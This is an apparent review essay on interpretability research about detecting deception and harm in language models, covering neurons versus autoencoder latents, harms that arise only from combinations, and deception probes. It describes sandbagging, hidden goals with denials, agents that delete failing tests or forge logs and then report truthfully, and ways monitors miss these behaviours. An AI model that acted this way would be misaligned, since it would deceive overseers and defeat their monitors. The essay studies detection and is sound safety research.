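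On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5%, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A stronger penalty made the correlations worse. Levinson also had a language model use descriptions of the latents to tell real examples of their activity from altered ones. The average score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Gemma 2 9B, a newer and larger model, this score rose by 8.6%, but the autoencoders had not finished training.

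These gains are small, and the merging in Levinson's examples differs from the blue square case. An ordinary autoencoder had one latent for "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", and the new method separated the two senses. That latent was active for one sense *or* the other, whereas a "blue square" latent is active when blue *and* square occur together. The method could also remove a latent for a combination that the model has stored. If the combination's direction is close to the sum of its parts, the penalty would push the dictionary away from it.

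### Neurons instead of latents

Neurons avoid part of this problem because they are part of the model. In each feedforward block of a transformer, every neuron computes one number from the activation it receives, and the block multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the activation. Many researchers gave up on interpreting neurons because each seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the features.

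In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and which weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

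Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts have grown outwards from a single concept. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had combined unrelated things at random.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, studied what neurons add to an activation as well as what activates them. They read these additions with the Jacobian lens, a way to read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

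One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active both for a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for the author of a gospel (John), and in both cases it added "John". The neuron supplies one reusable part, although it seems to mix unrelated topics when judged by its inputs.

Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model can therefore store a fact without having one neuron dedicated to it. The same may be true of a familiar trick, so a search for a single "invented test log" neuron could fail even if the model had learned the trick thoroughly.

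Other work supports neurons as a practical choice of unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder latents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant role, though some combined unrelated ones.

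That sparsity figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In each of the four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000. Cammarata's 90% concerns what each neuron does, so these results don't contradict it. But even if every neuron has one clear function, explaining how a large model processes a single token may involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

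Using neurons as the units doesn't determine how fine the units should be, either. When Cammarata trained image models of different sizes, a small model had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger models had neurons for specific cars. This is much like feature splitting, but with a larger model instead of a larger dictionary. If language models behave the same way, larger ones may have more neurons for specific combinations.

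A neuron for a combination is still better evidence of storage than an autoencoder latent, because the model itself computes the neuron's activation and uses its output. It makes sense to find candidates with autoencoders of several sizes, as Leask and colleagues recommend, and then check whether the model's neurons respond to each candidate as a unit. But a neuron that responds to the Titanic may get its input from features for ships, ice and disasters in earlier layers. The network would then contain both the separate concepts and their combination, and a probe's success would depend on the layer it reads.

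Neurons may also help show what changes when further training teaches a model something new. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after training that gave them hidden behaviours. They found that the new behaviours reused functions the neurons already had. If a deceptive trick learned through reinforcement learning also reuses existing functions, detectors for those functions could detect parts of it. However, researchers had deliberately given these models the hidden behaviours, and a trick that a company accidentally rewards many thousands of times might change a model differently.

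Some researchers no longer see a complete list of units as the main goal. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on problems that affect safety more immediately, including how to detect misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text.

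### What would count as evidence of a stored unit

One way to look for storage without choosing between latents and neurons is to measure what is left of an activation once its parts are accounted for. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, did this for words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged the activations for each word in each class and split every average into four terms:

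$$M_{i,c} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{i,c}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is what word $i$ contributes in either class, $\beta_c$ is what class $c$ contributes to every word, and $\gamma_{i,c}$ is the interaction. For example, one number in the activation might average 1 for "walk" as a noun and 3 as a verb, and 2 for "plan" as a noun and 4 as a verb. Being a verb adds 2 for both words, so the interaction is zero. If "plan" as a verb averaged 8 instead, being a verb would add 2 for "walk" and 6 for "plan", and the interaction would be 1 or −1 for each of the four combinations of word and class.

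In the deepest layers of six small models, the interaction between word and class made up 10–25% of the word-by-class structure, compared with 4–8% for class alone. The interaction was nearly absent before the first layer. In the largest model of each of the two families, a probe could still tell nouns from verbs with at least 90% accuracy after the researchers removed the direction that all verbs share. Part of what makes "walk" a verb in these models is thus specific to "walk". By analogy, a probe for what all lies have in common might miss part of what marks a particular lie.

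As with the drug-name scores, though, an interaction can arise without storage. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class effects only added up. Of the networks with a ReLU, a standard nonlinear unit that outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, 45% showed a reliable interaction, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Suppose a ReLU's input starts at −1, and a false claim and a forged file each add 1. The output is 0 with neither or only one of them, and 1 with both. The network responds specially to the combination although it has stored nothing about this pair. The interactions in the artificial networks were tiny, typically about half a percent of the structure in the widest ones, so this may not explain all of the 10–25%. However, a transformer has many nonlinear layers, and their effects could build up.

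Better evidence would be a causal effect that remains after accounting for the parts. For example, researchers could measure how likely a model is to keep hiding a forged test log when the user asks about it. Suppose inserting the direction for a false claim raises the log-odds of hiding the forgery by 1, inserting the direction for a forged file raises them by 1.5, and the model's actual activation for the whole trick raises them by 4. The parts together account for 2.5 of the 4. The researchers would then remove the interaction from the activation, leave the parts in place, and check whether the effect falls to about 2.5. Removing a random component of the same size should reduce the effect much less.

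The interaction is hard to separate fully from the parts. In the noun and verb experiment, 11–24% of the interaction lay in directions shared with the words and classes. Deleting those directions would remove some of what is specific to the combination, so a test could miss a stored unit.

Even a clear causal effect would not be enough to show storage, because the ReLU in the example would also produce one. The researchers would need to repeat the test on combinations the model has never encountered, made from equally familiar parts. If these have the same extra effect, the model is computing it by a general rule, and the combination is productive even though its code is not additive. Storage becomes the better explanation if the extra effect appears only for familiar combinations, especially if the effect is missing from a copy of the model saved before those combinations appeared in training.

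Houghton and colleagues measured the interaction but did not intervene on it. The patching experiments on drug names came closer to a causal test. But where a real name had more effect than an invented one with the same ending, the real stem, the combination or both could have caused the difference.

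## Harm that arises only from a combination

A forged test log and a false report about it are each suspicious on their own, so a detector for either one could flag the problem. Other harm arises only when harmless parts are combined. A photo of a walnut cake is harmless, and so is the message "My son is allergic to nuts. How big a slice should I give him?" Suggesting a slice size is dangerous only when the two arrive together. If one filter checks only the image and another checks only the text, neither can detect the danger.

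Deception can also arise from the combination of an action and a true report. An agent that deletes the failing tests can truthfully report that it ran the tests and that none failed. A probe for false statements has nothing to detect, because every statement in the report is true.

A detector that receives both halves of a harmful combination may still fail if it only adds up evidence. Adding is enough when there is only one dangerous pair. If a walnut cake and a child's nut allergy each score 1, the pair scores 2, and a threshold of 1.5 flags the pair but neither half alone. Suppose there is also a milk pudding and a second child, who is allergic to milk. Each dessert is now dangerous for one child and safe for the other. As with black circles and white triangles in the compositional code for coloured shapes, no weighted sum can flag both dangerous pairs without also flagging a safe one.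 The detector needs a feature for the match between dessert and allergy, which the model has to compute.

### Swapping each half for a harmless twin

Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, looked for traces of such combinations in models that accept both images and text. They took 167 pairs from a public benchmark in which the image and the request are each harmless but the pair is not. They then replaced the image, the request or both with a harmless substitute, which gives four cells:

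| | Original request | Substitute request |
|---|---|---|
| **Original image** | Harmful | Harmless |
| **Substitute image** | Harmless | Harmless |

Each of the two cells with only one original half had two versions, so every item produced six inputs, for a total of 1,002. Lee and colleagues ran them through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that they had fine-tuned to refuse harmful pairs. At each of 14 layers, they averaged the activations over the text tokens that follow the image.

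The arithmetic is the same as for the parts of a drug name, but with vectors instead of probabilities. Let $h_0$ be the activation when both halves are substitutes. The original image adds $\tau$, the original request adds $\rho$, and the two together add an interaction, $\xi$:

$$h_{\text{both}} = h_0 + \tau + \rho + \xi.$$

A common way to find a direction for harm is to subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. Of the five harmless inputs for each item, two contain the original image and two contain the original request, so their average is $h_0 + \tfrac{2}{5}\tau + \tfrac{2}{5}\rho$. The difference is

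$$\xi + \tfrac{3}{5}(\tau + \rho).$$

This direction contains the interaction and three-fifths of each separate effect. Applying the subtraction used in the holistic drug-name score to the four activations would give a direction for the interaction alone. Lee and colleagues also define this second direction, but their tables of detection results don't include it.

They fitted directions on half the items and tested them on the other half. Four of the methods, including an ordinary linear probe, reached an AUROC of 1.000 at their best layer. The difference of averages reached 0.829, and four random directions averaged 0.678. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, the same four methods scored between 0.899 and 1.000. The activations therefore separate harmful pairs from their harmless twins very well.

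However, a perfect score doesn't show that the activations contain an interaction. Suppose $\xi$ is zero and $\tau$ and $\rho$ are orthogonal, each with length 1. The difference of averages is then $0.6(\tau + \rho)$, which gives a score of 1.2 to the full pair, 0.6 to an input with one original half, and 0 to an input with none. The AUROC is 1 even though the code is purely additive. The separate effects don't have to concern danger either. If the benchmark's requests were longer than the substitutes and its images more cluttered, the sum of those two differences could also distinguish the full pairs.

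A stricter test would pair the image from one item with the request from another. Both would be originals, but most pairs would be harmless, like the walnut cake and the milk allergy. A detector that adds up evidence from the image and the request would still flag these pairs, but one that responds to the match between them would not.

Fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's share of safe answers on the benchmark from 26.3% to 69.5%, so it may have created much of what the directions detect. The fine-tuned model doesn't seem to depend on those directions when it refuses. Deleting any of the four best ones from its activations lowered the share of safe answers by at most 7.5 percentage points, less than deleting four random directions did.

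Clean examples of this kind of harm are scarce, which makes it hard to train a detector. To produce the fine-tuning data, Lee and colleagues had a larger model examine 122,218 ordinary photos and, where it could, write a question that was harmful only when paired with the photo. The model wrote 8,211 questions, and 710 passed the checks. Of the rejected questions, 3,244 already sounded harmful without the photo, 3,349 were still harmless with it, and 908 relied on something the photo did not clearly show.

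### Predicting harmful choices from separate scores

Interactions can also appear in a model's choices. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it could protect a goal only by doing something harmful. The 14 goals ranged from finishing a weekly report on time to preventing deaths. The 18 harms ranged from minor ones, such as sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider, to far more serious ones. Pairing every goal with every harm produced 252 conflicts. The model answered each question with a single letter, and the researchers measured the log-odds of it choosing the harmful option, averaged over ten versions of the question.

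They scored the goals and harms separately, and no question compared a goal with a harm. The language model judged which of two goals would be worse to lose, or which of two harmful acts would be worse to perform. They then used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons, to turn the answers into one score per item. The difference between two items' scores gives the log-odds that the language model judges the first worse than the second. The resulting rankings agreed with 99% of the goal comparisons and 98% of the harm comparisons.

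Jaipersaud and Creager then predicted the log-odds of the harmful choice for goal $i$ and harm $j$ by addition:

$$D_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G\, G_i - \beta_H\, H_j,$$

where $G_i$ is the importance of the goal, $H_j$ is the severity of the harm, and the other three numbers are the same for all conflicts. For example, if $\alpha = 0$ and both slopes are 2, a goal with a score of 1 and a harm with a score of 0 give log-odds of 2, or an 88% chance of the harmful choice. Raising the severity to 1 brings the log-odds to 0 and the chance to 50%. Working in log-odds avoids the false interactions that can appear when a model's internal totals become probabilities.

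To test the formula, they fitted it to some of the conflicts and used it to predict the others. The table shows R² for pairings left out of the fitting. R² is the share of the variation in the log-odds that a prediction explains.

| Prediction based on | R² |
|---|---|
| Goal score only | 0.234 |
| Harm score only | 0.302 |
| Both scores, added | 0.558 |
| Both scores, plus an adjustment for each category of harm | 0.590 |
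| Both scores, plus their product | 0.592 |
| A separate effect for each goal and each harm, added | 0.810 |
| The same, plus an interaction | 0.888 |

The simple formula did almost as well when all the conflicts with a particular goal (0.544) or a particular harm (0.557) were left out. It still used the score for that goal or harm, so a developer would have to compare a new harm with familiar ones before using it.

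The formula misses about 44% of the variation, but additive effects account for most of that. Giving every goal and harm its own effect raises R² by 0.25 while keeping the model additive. Qwen must therefore treat some goals and harms fairly consistently across pairings, but differently from what their scores imply. Adding an interaction term, the product of one further number for each goal and one for each harm, raises R² by another 0.08. The remaining 0.11 could be measurement error or more complicated interactions.

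The adjustment for categories tests whether safety training taught the model to reject all deception or all coercion on principle, as some people refuse to trade things such as a human life for any amount of money. If it had, those categories would have been much less acceptable than their severity scores suggest. The small gain from the adjustment is evidence against this.

These results come from one model, and from questions that state the whole conflict in a few lines. Embedding 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios moved the log-odds towards refusal by a roughly constant amount and mostly preserved the order of the conflicts (rank correlation 0.69). When the model had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in 2.8% of runs, and in 84% it neither took that action nor refused. Jaipersaud and Creager did not test whether the additive formula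 predicts behaviour in the mailbox setting.

### Why additive choices don't prove an additive code

Additive choices can come from a network with no additive code at all. Imagine a network with two goals, two harms and one neuron for each of the four pairings. If the neurons contribute these amounts to the log-odds of the harmful choice, the choices are perfectly additive:

| | Mild harm | Severe harm |
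|---|---|---|
| **Important goal** | 3 | 1 |
| **Minor goal** | 2 | 0 |

The important goal always adds 1 and the severe harm always subtracts 2. But each pairing is stored as its own unit, as in the local code for coloured shapes, so a probe for severe harm would miss any pairing that was not in the probe's training data.

Qwen is unlikely to work like this, because few of the 252 pairings can have occurred in its training data. It probably computes its answer from the goal and the harm, which would make its choices productive. There are many ways it could do this. For instance, it might represent the goal's importance at one token and the harm's severity at another, and compare them only in its last layers. Jaipersaud and Creager measured the model's outputs but not its activations, so we can't learn from their results which layer or token a probe should read, or whether a linear probe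 would work.

Their conflicts also differ from the walnut cake because each of the 18 acts is harmful whatever goal it protects. The pairing affects only whether the model chooses the act. Each act also appears openly in the question, so a detector for the harmful act would have something to find in all 252 conflicts.

### Weights and features that different harms share

If a model handled every kind of harm separately, removing what it needs for one kind should leave the others intact. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested this by setting individual weights to zero in three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They first estimated how much each weight $W$ contributes to a set of harmful answers with

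$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where $L$ is a loss that rises as the answers become less likely. A strongly negative value means that removing the weight would make the harmful answers much less likely. They kept the weights with the most negative values and excluded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing 0.0005–0.001% of a model's parameters (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model) greatly reduced its ability to write harmful answers, even when the researchers prevented it from refusing. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The targeted removal left most other abilities intact, though the models became worse at following instructions and refused harmless requests more often.

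The weights that the researchers identified using one kind of harm also mattered for other kinds. For example, the weights for malware mattered for hate speech and for instructions that could lead to physical injury. To make the test fair, they removed training examples that belonged to both categories being compared. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

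This is strong evidence that the models need some of the same weights to produce different kinds of harm, but those weights may not represent what the harms have in common. Removing weights that every kind of harm depends on would disable them all, even if those weights held no knowledge of any harmful subject. Orgad and colleagues point out that they have shown that the weights are necessary, but not that they are sufficient, since a model stripped of all its other weights stops working. Training a pruned model on 30 harmful examples also restored much of its ability to produce harm, which suggests that the knowledge of each subject had remained elsewhere in the model.

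Safety training may partly cause this sharing of weights. In a copy of OLMo 3 7B saved after training on example answers, removing weights could cut harmful output by only 38.5% without a large loss of accuracy on trivia questions (again with refusals prevented). In a copy saved after the next stage, which taught the model to prefer better answers to worse ones, removing weights could cut harmful output by 94.1% under the same conditions. If that training groups together whatever developers want a model to refuse, a kind of harm that nobody thought to include might not use the shared weights.

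There also seems to be more than one shared mechanism. Training a model on bad advice in a narrow field, such as medicine, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues found weights that contribute to this effect in several fields, but removing the weights for harmful answers did not prevent it.

The most important limit for monitors is that models use largely different weights to write harmful text and to recognize it. The pruned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what was wrong with them. Shared weights for writing different kinds of harmful text therefore don't guarantee that a detector, which relies on recognition, will recognize a new kind of harm.

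Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied the features that lead a model to refuse, which is closer to studying recognition. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate a feedforward block instead of reconstructing an activation. They switched off one feature at a time and, among the refused requests that had activated it, counted how many the model then answered. They used a second model to compare the answers before and after and suggest what each feature does. The table shows six of the ten features they interpreted in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model.

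| Suggested role | How specific | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for confidential information | High | 85.2% |
| Short, direct commands | Very high | 82.4% |
| Practical instructions for a harmful activity | High | 79.1% |
| Disinformation and damage to reputations | Moderate | 57.5% |
| Manipulation and deception | Moderate | 55.6% |
| Nearly every kind of harm | Very low | 49.0% |

Some of these features seem to depend on the action a request calls for, some on its wording and some on its subject. Such features could combine productively. For instance, a short command to reveal a confidential record would fall under both the wording feature and the subject feature, even if the model had never encountered that request.

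However, the labels are only hypotheses, because they are based on another model's interpretation of before-and-after examples. The features also come from the transcoder's dictionary, which may split or merge the model's own representations. Swain and Dutta conclude that the most specialized features matter most, but in a separate set of tests, switching off the feature for short commands eliminated 65% of refusals instead of 82.4%.

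Refusal also appears to depend on several of these features at once. In 182 cases, rewording a request led the model to answer something it had previously refused. Restoring a single feature to its earlier level brought the refusal back in only 27 of them. Reusable parts can produce this kind of interaction, as in the earlier ReLU example.

### Reusable parts or special combinations

The shared weights and features suggest that models treat openly harmful requests productively, using some of the same components for many kinds of harm. A monitor that reads one of those components has a reasonable chance of recognizing a harmful request on a new subject. However, the causal evidence for sharing is stronger for writing harmful text than for recognizing it, which is what a monitor needs to do.

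When harm exists only in a combination, the model first has to work out that the parts are dangerous together. If it does, and passes the result to the components that respond to open harm, a detector for those components could catch a new combination that detectors for the separate parts would miss. That detector would have to read a layer after the model has made the connection. If the model never makes the connection, as may have happened in many of the cases that the original Qwen model answered unsafely, its activations may contain no sign of danger to detect.

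We can't infer from the audit of image-and-request pairs how often models make this connection, because its near-perfect detectors may have relied on the image and the request separately. None of the four studies trained a detector on openly harmful requests and then tested it on pairs whose parts are harmful only together.

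## Detectors tested on kinds of deception and harm absent from their training

If a model represents a new lie with features it also uses for familiar ones, a detector trained on familiar lies has a good chance of catching it. When researchers trained detectors on some kinds of deception and tested them on others, the AUROCs ranged from below 0.5 to 0.997. Much of that variation seems to come from how the researchers trained and used the detectors, rather than from how the models represent deception.

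### A probe for dishonest instructions

Much of this work builds on a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researchers tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and insert the same statement as its answer in both cases. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. To stop the probe from simply checking whether the statement is true, the researchers leave out the statement's last five tokens. For example, they stop when the model has processed "The blue whale is the", but not yet "largest" or "smallest".

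Although the training examples were trivial, the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on more serious behaviour, such as sandbagging and concealing insider trading. But it also often flagged harmless fiction and role-play, and sometimes completely honest answers. A story contains statements the model doesn't believe, so a probe may flag it even though the story deceives nobody.

### One probe or many

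Natarajan and colleagues studied what makes such a probe transfer. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC, and the facts for only 2.5%. Results were similar in Llama 3.3 70B. They then had another language model write many general instructions, along with instructions for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, forgery and white lies. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers.

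| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues ran all the probes for specific types on each dataset and reported the best result. Suppose one probe scores 0.9 on the first of two datasets and 0.5 on the second, and another probe does the reverse. Both average 0.7, but picking the better one for each dataset gives 0.9. An operator can't pick the best probe for a new kind of deception without labelled examples of it. Luck also raises the figure, though probably not by much, since the probe that did best on half of a dataset also came first on the other half in 45% of cases, against 6.25% by chance.

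The ceiling applies to these probes, not to linear probes in general. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. They may have relied on quirks of each dataset, but their scores show that a linear probe can separate the honest answers from the deceptive ones within those datasets. The low averages are therefore evidence about the detectors and don't settle how Gemma represents deception.

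The original instructions did worst on a dataset in which a role puts the model under pressure to contradict a fact it knows. The probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies (AUROC 0.374). In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about software problems in the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when a model fails to do what its role calls for, even if the role calls for lying. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. On sandbagging, the original instructions scored only 0.518 in Gemma, far below the early result, so success in one model may not carry over to another.

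Knowing the type of deception in advance helps, but not reliably. Natarajan and colleagues generated a test set for each of the 16 types. The probe with matching instructions beat the original probe on 12 of them, but was among the three best on only 8. One reason is that the types overlap. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types gave very similar scores across the ten datasets, with an average correlation of 0.85. Only the counterfeiting probe gave scores unlike those of every other probe. The overlap suggests that the model has a few broad features for deception rather than 16 separate ones, although probes can also give similar scores because they share a flaw.

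Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which deceptions worry them most and choose probes to match, rather than look for a universal detector. The advice is sensible for probes of this kind, but each was trained on simple facts and a single pair of instructions, not on a mixture of deceptions. The results are good evidence that no single pair of instructions is enough, but they don't rule out a universal detector with broader training.

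### Training on a single kind of deception

In the Llama-3.1-8B study described earlier, Yoo and Skapars raised a role-play probe's AUROC on sandbagging from 0.606 to 0.832 by restricting the probe to directions chosen using labelled examples of sandbagging. Because the choice relied on those labels, the 0.832 is a ceiling, like the 0.797 above.

They also tried to choose directions without such examples. For each of 100 directions, a language model compared the role-play answers at the two extremes and rated how well the contrast would apply to other situations. A probe restricted to the 19 directions with the top rating scored 0.662 on sandbagging, a small improvement. On an insider-trading dataset, it raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881, close to the ceiling of 0.929. Choosing the directions that the first probe had weighted most heavily instead didn't help. A description in words can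 therefore help find the features that role-play shares with other deceptions, but ordinary probe training doesn't favour them.

Training a detector on more examples of one kind of deception can make it worse at detecting other kinds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive, and the model then said whether a simple statement was true. The probes had access only to the question, the reply and the model's activations, not to the system prompt. After training on 3,000 examples, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on this type of lie and 0.67 on three other types.

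The probes' performance varied widely across the new types. They did best when a model claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. Some of those lies also followed an instruction to lie, so they resembled the training examples. The probes did worst when a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, with an AUROC of 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. On this type, a probe that used only a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to its own words did slightly better than one that also used activations.

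As the number of training examples grew, scores on new types of lie held steady up to about 560 examples and then fell slightly, while scores on the training type kept rising. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra examples fitted the probe more closely to features of that one type. The models encoded the other lies in the same way throughout and only the probe changed, so these results concern the detector.

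### Training on 28 families of falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built the largest dataset so far for training deception probes. Its 163,016 transcripts fall into 28 families, which differ in topic or format, and half of the transcripts end with a falsehood. They narrowed the target from deception to *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false. In nearly all the training examples, a reader can tell that the statement is false from the transcript alone or from common knowledge, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used.

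About three quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with a follow-up question added at the end. After the assistant gives an honest or deceptive answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and "no" is the reverse.

A detector can't find these falsehoods by adding up separate evidence about the first answer and the reply, for the same reason that an additive score couldn't detect a false claim about a test result. Yet in Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, linear probes averaged 0.925 on transcripts they hadn't trained on. The model had therefore probably computed the mismatch between the two and represented it in a form that a weighted sum can detect. This evidence covers only families of falsehood that the probes had trained on.

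Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs. The simplest averages linear probes from six layers, all reading the last token. The largest, called the axial probe, is a transformer with about 7 million parameters that reads the whole last exchange at all six layers. In most tests, they asked the model a follow-up question about its conduct and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two benchmarks in which some agents secretly carry out an unauthorized side task, the best probes scored 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the best text monitors that read only the agents' actions.

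More training data helped throughout the range tested, from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena for all four probe designs in all three models. The gain was small, at most 0.026, for eleven of the twelve combinations of probe and model, and 0.175 for the other.

### Lies about hidden goals

A harder test uses falsehoods that nobody can identify from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it denied having. One copy made up citations when answering questions about AI safety, and another silently assumed the user was a woman and adjusted its advice. The researchers asked each copy about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. Each copy denied them all, so only the denials of its own goal were lies.

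Although trained on visible falsehoods, the axial probe reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight copies. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two others that made assumptions about the user's gender. A reader can't tell from the text which denials are false, so the probe must rely on something in the activations that differs between true and false ones. The model therefore probably represents a lie about its own goals partly in the same way as a falsehood that contradicts the conversation. This is the strongest evidence among the deception results here that a component of deception carries over to a new kind.

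A simpler method, asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of "No" and "Yes", did as well as the axial probe. Its median AUROC across the eight copies was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The shared component may thus be the model's own judgement of whether it was truthful, which affects these probabilities even when "Yes" remains more likely.

They found similar results when they first established what a model believed. They asked a multiple-choice question ten times, kept it only if the model always gave the same answer, and then added a hint pointing to a different answer. In Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, both the axial probe and the model's own yes-or-no probabilities distinguished insincere answers from sincere ones almost perfectly.

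The probe failed on a copy that answers maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, with an AUROC of 0.63 on that copy's denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when they asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the transcript contained an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports this explanation.

Another failure depended on how the system prompt described the user. One copy of the model promoted a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials when the prompt described an enterprise customer, at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 2% of them when the prompt described a free customer. The researchers suggest that when serving free users, the model in effect believes it has no hidden goal. If so, those denials aren't knowing lies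 and the probe is correct not to flag them, but an operator who tested only the free version would still miss the promotion.

The researchers also trained a separate probe for each copy on that copy's activations after fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a probe trained before fine-tuning would still work after it.

### Why some probes transfer and others don't

Natarajan and colleagues found that the best probe depends on the kind of deception, which seems to conflict with Hollinsworth and colleagues' finding that a single probe transfers widely if it has enough training data. There are several possible explanations, and the studies allow a partial test of each.

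More varied training data may help detectors recognise new kinds of deception. The probes that scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on new deceptions had trained on only one pair of instructions, one role-play dataset or one type of lie. In the earlier example of a partly stored concept, training a probe in more settings improved its performance in a new one. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested variety directly by keeping the number of transcripts fixed and drawing them from between 1 and 28 families. They found that variety mattered less than the amount of data. With 6,000 transcripts, the clear gains over a single family were between 0.016 and 0.049 AUROC. With 39,000, going from 14 to 28 families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

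Variety may still matter, because a single family can already cover thousands of topics, and 19 of the 28 families share the same format, a conversation with a follow-up question. No family was large enough to test alone with more than about 7,500 transcripts. The experiment also covered only one model and measured performance only on SHADE-Arena, so it doesn't show whether variety helps with lies about hidden goals. But it does weaken the explanation that the 28 families work because of their number.

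More powerful probes generalize slightly better. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, making the probe 25 times larger raised its average AUROC on new types of lie by 0.030. On SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth's four designs scored within 0.05 of each other in most of the larger models, although the linear version for Qwen3.5-397B has about 25,000 parameters and the axial version has over 7 million. In Kimi K3, however, the linear version scored 0.89 and the two designs that read many tokens scored 0.98. Some of this difference may come from how much text a probe reads rather than from its size.

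Detection also depends on the model being monitored. Every probe did much worse on SHADE-Arena in the smallest model of each family, and two of the less encouraging studies used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. But Goyal and colleagues found poor transfer in models of up to 72 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the conflicting results.

The remaining explanation is that Hollinsworth's probes have a narrower target. They only have to find statements that the model believes to be false, while Natarajan's datasets include sandbagging, omissions and evasive answers that are technically true. The follow-up question turns many of these other deceptions into false statements. For example, the agent described earlier deletes the failing tests and then truthfully reports that none failed. If someone asks whether it did anything the user hadn't requested and it answers "No", it has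 lied. The probe then only has to detect a familiar kind of falsehood and doesn't need to recognize the original scheme.

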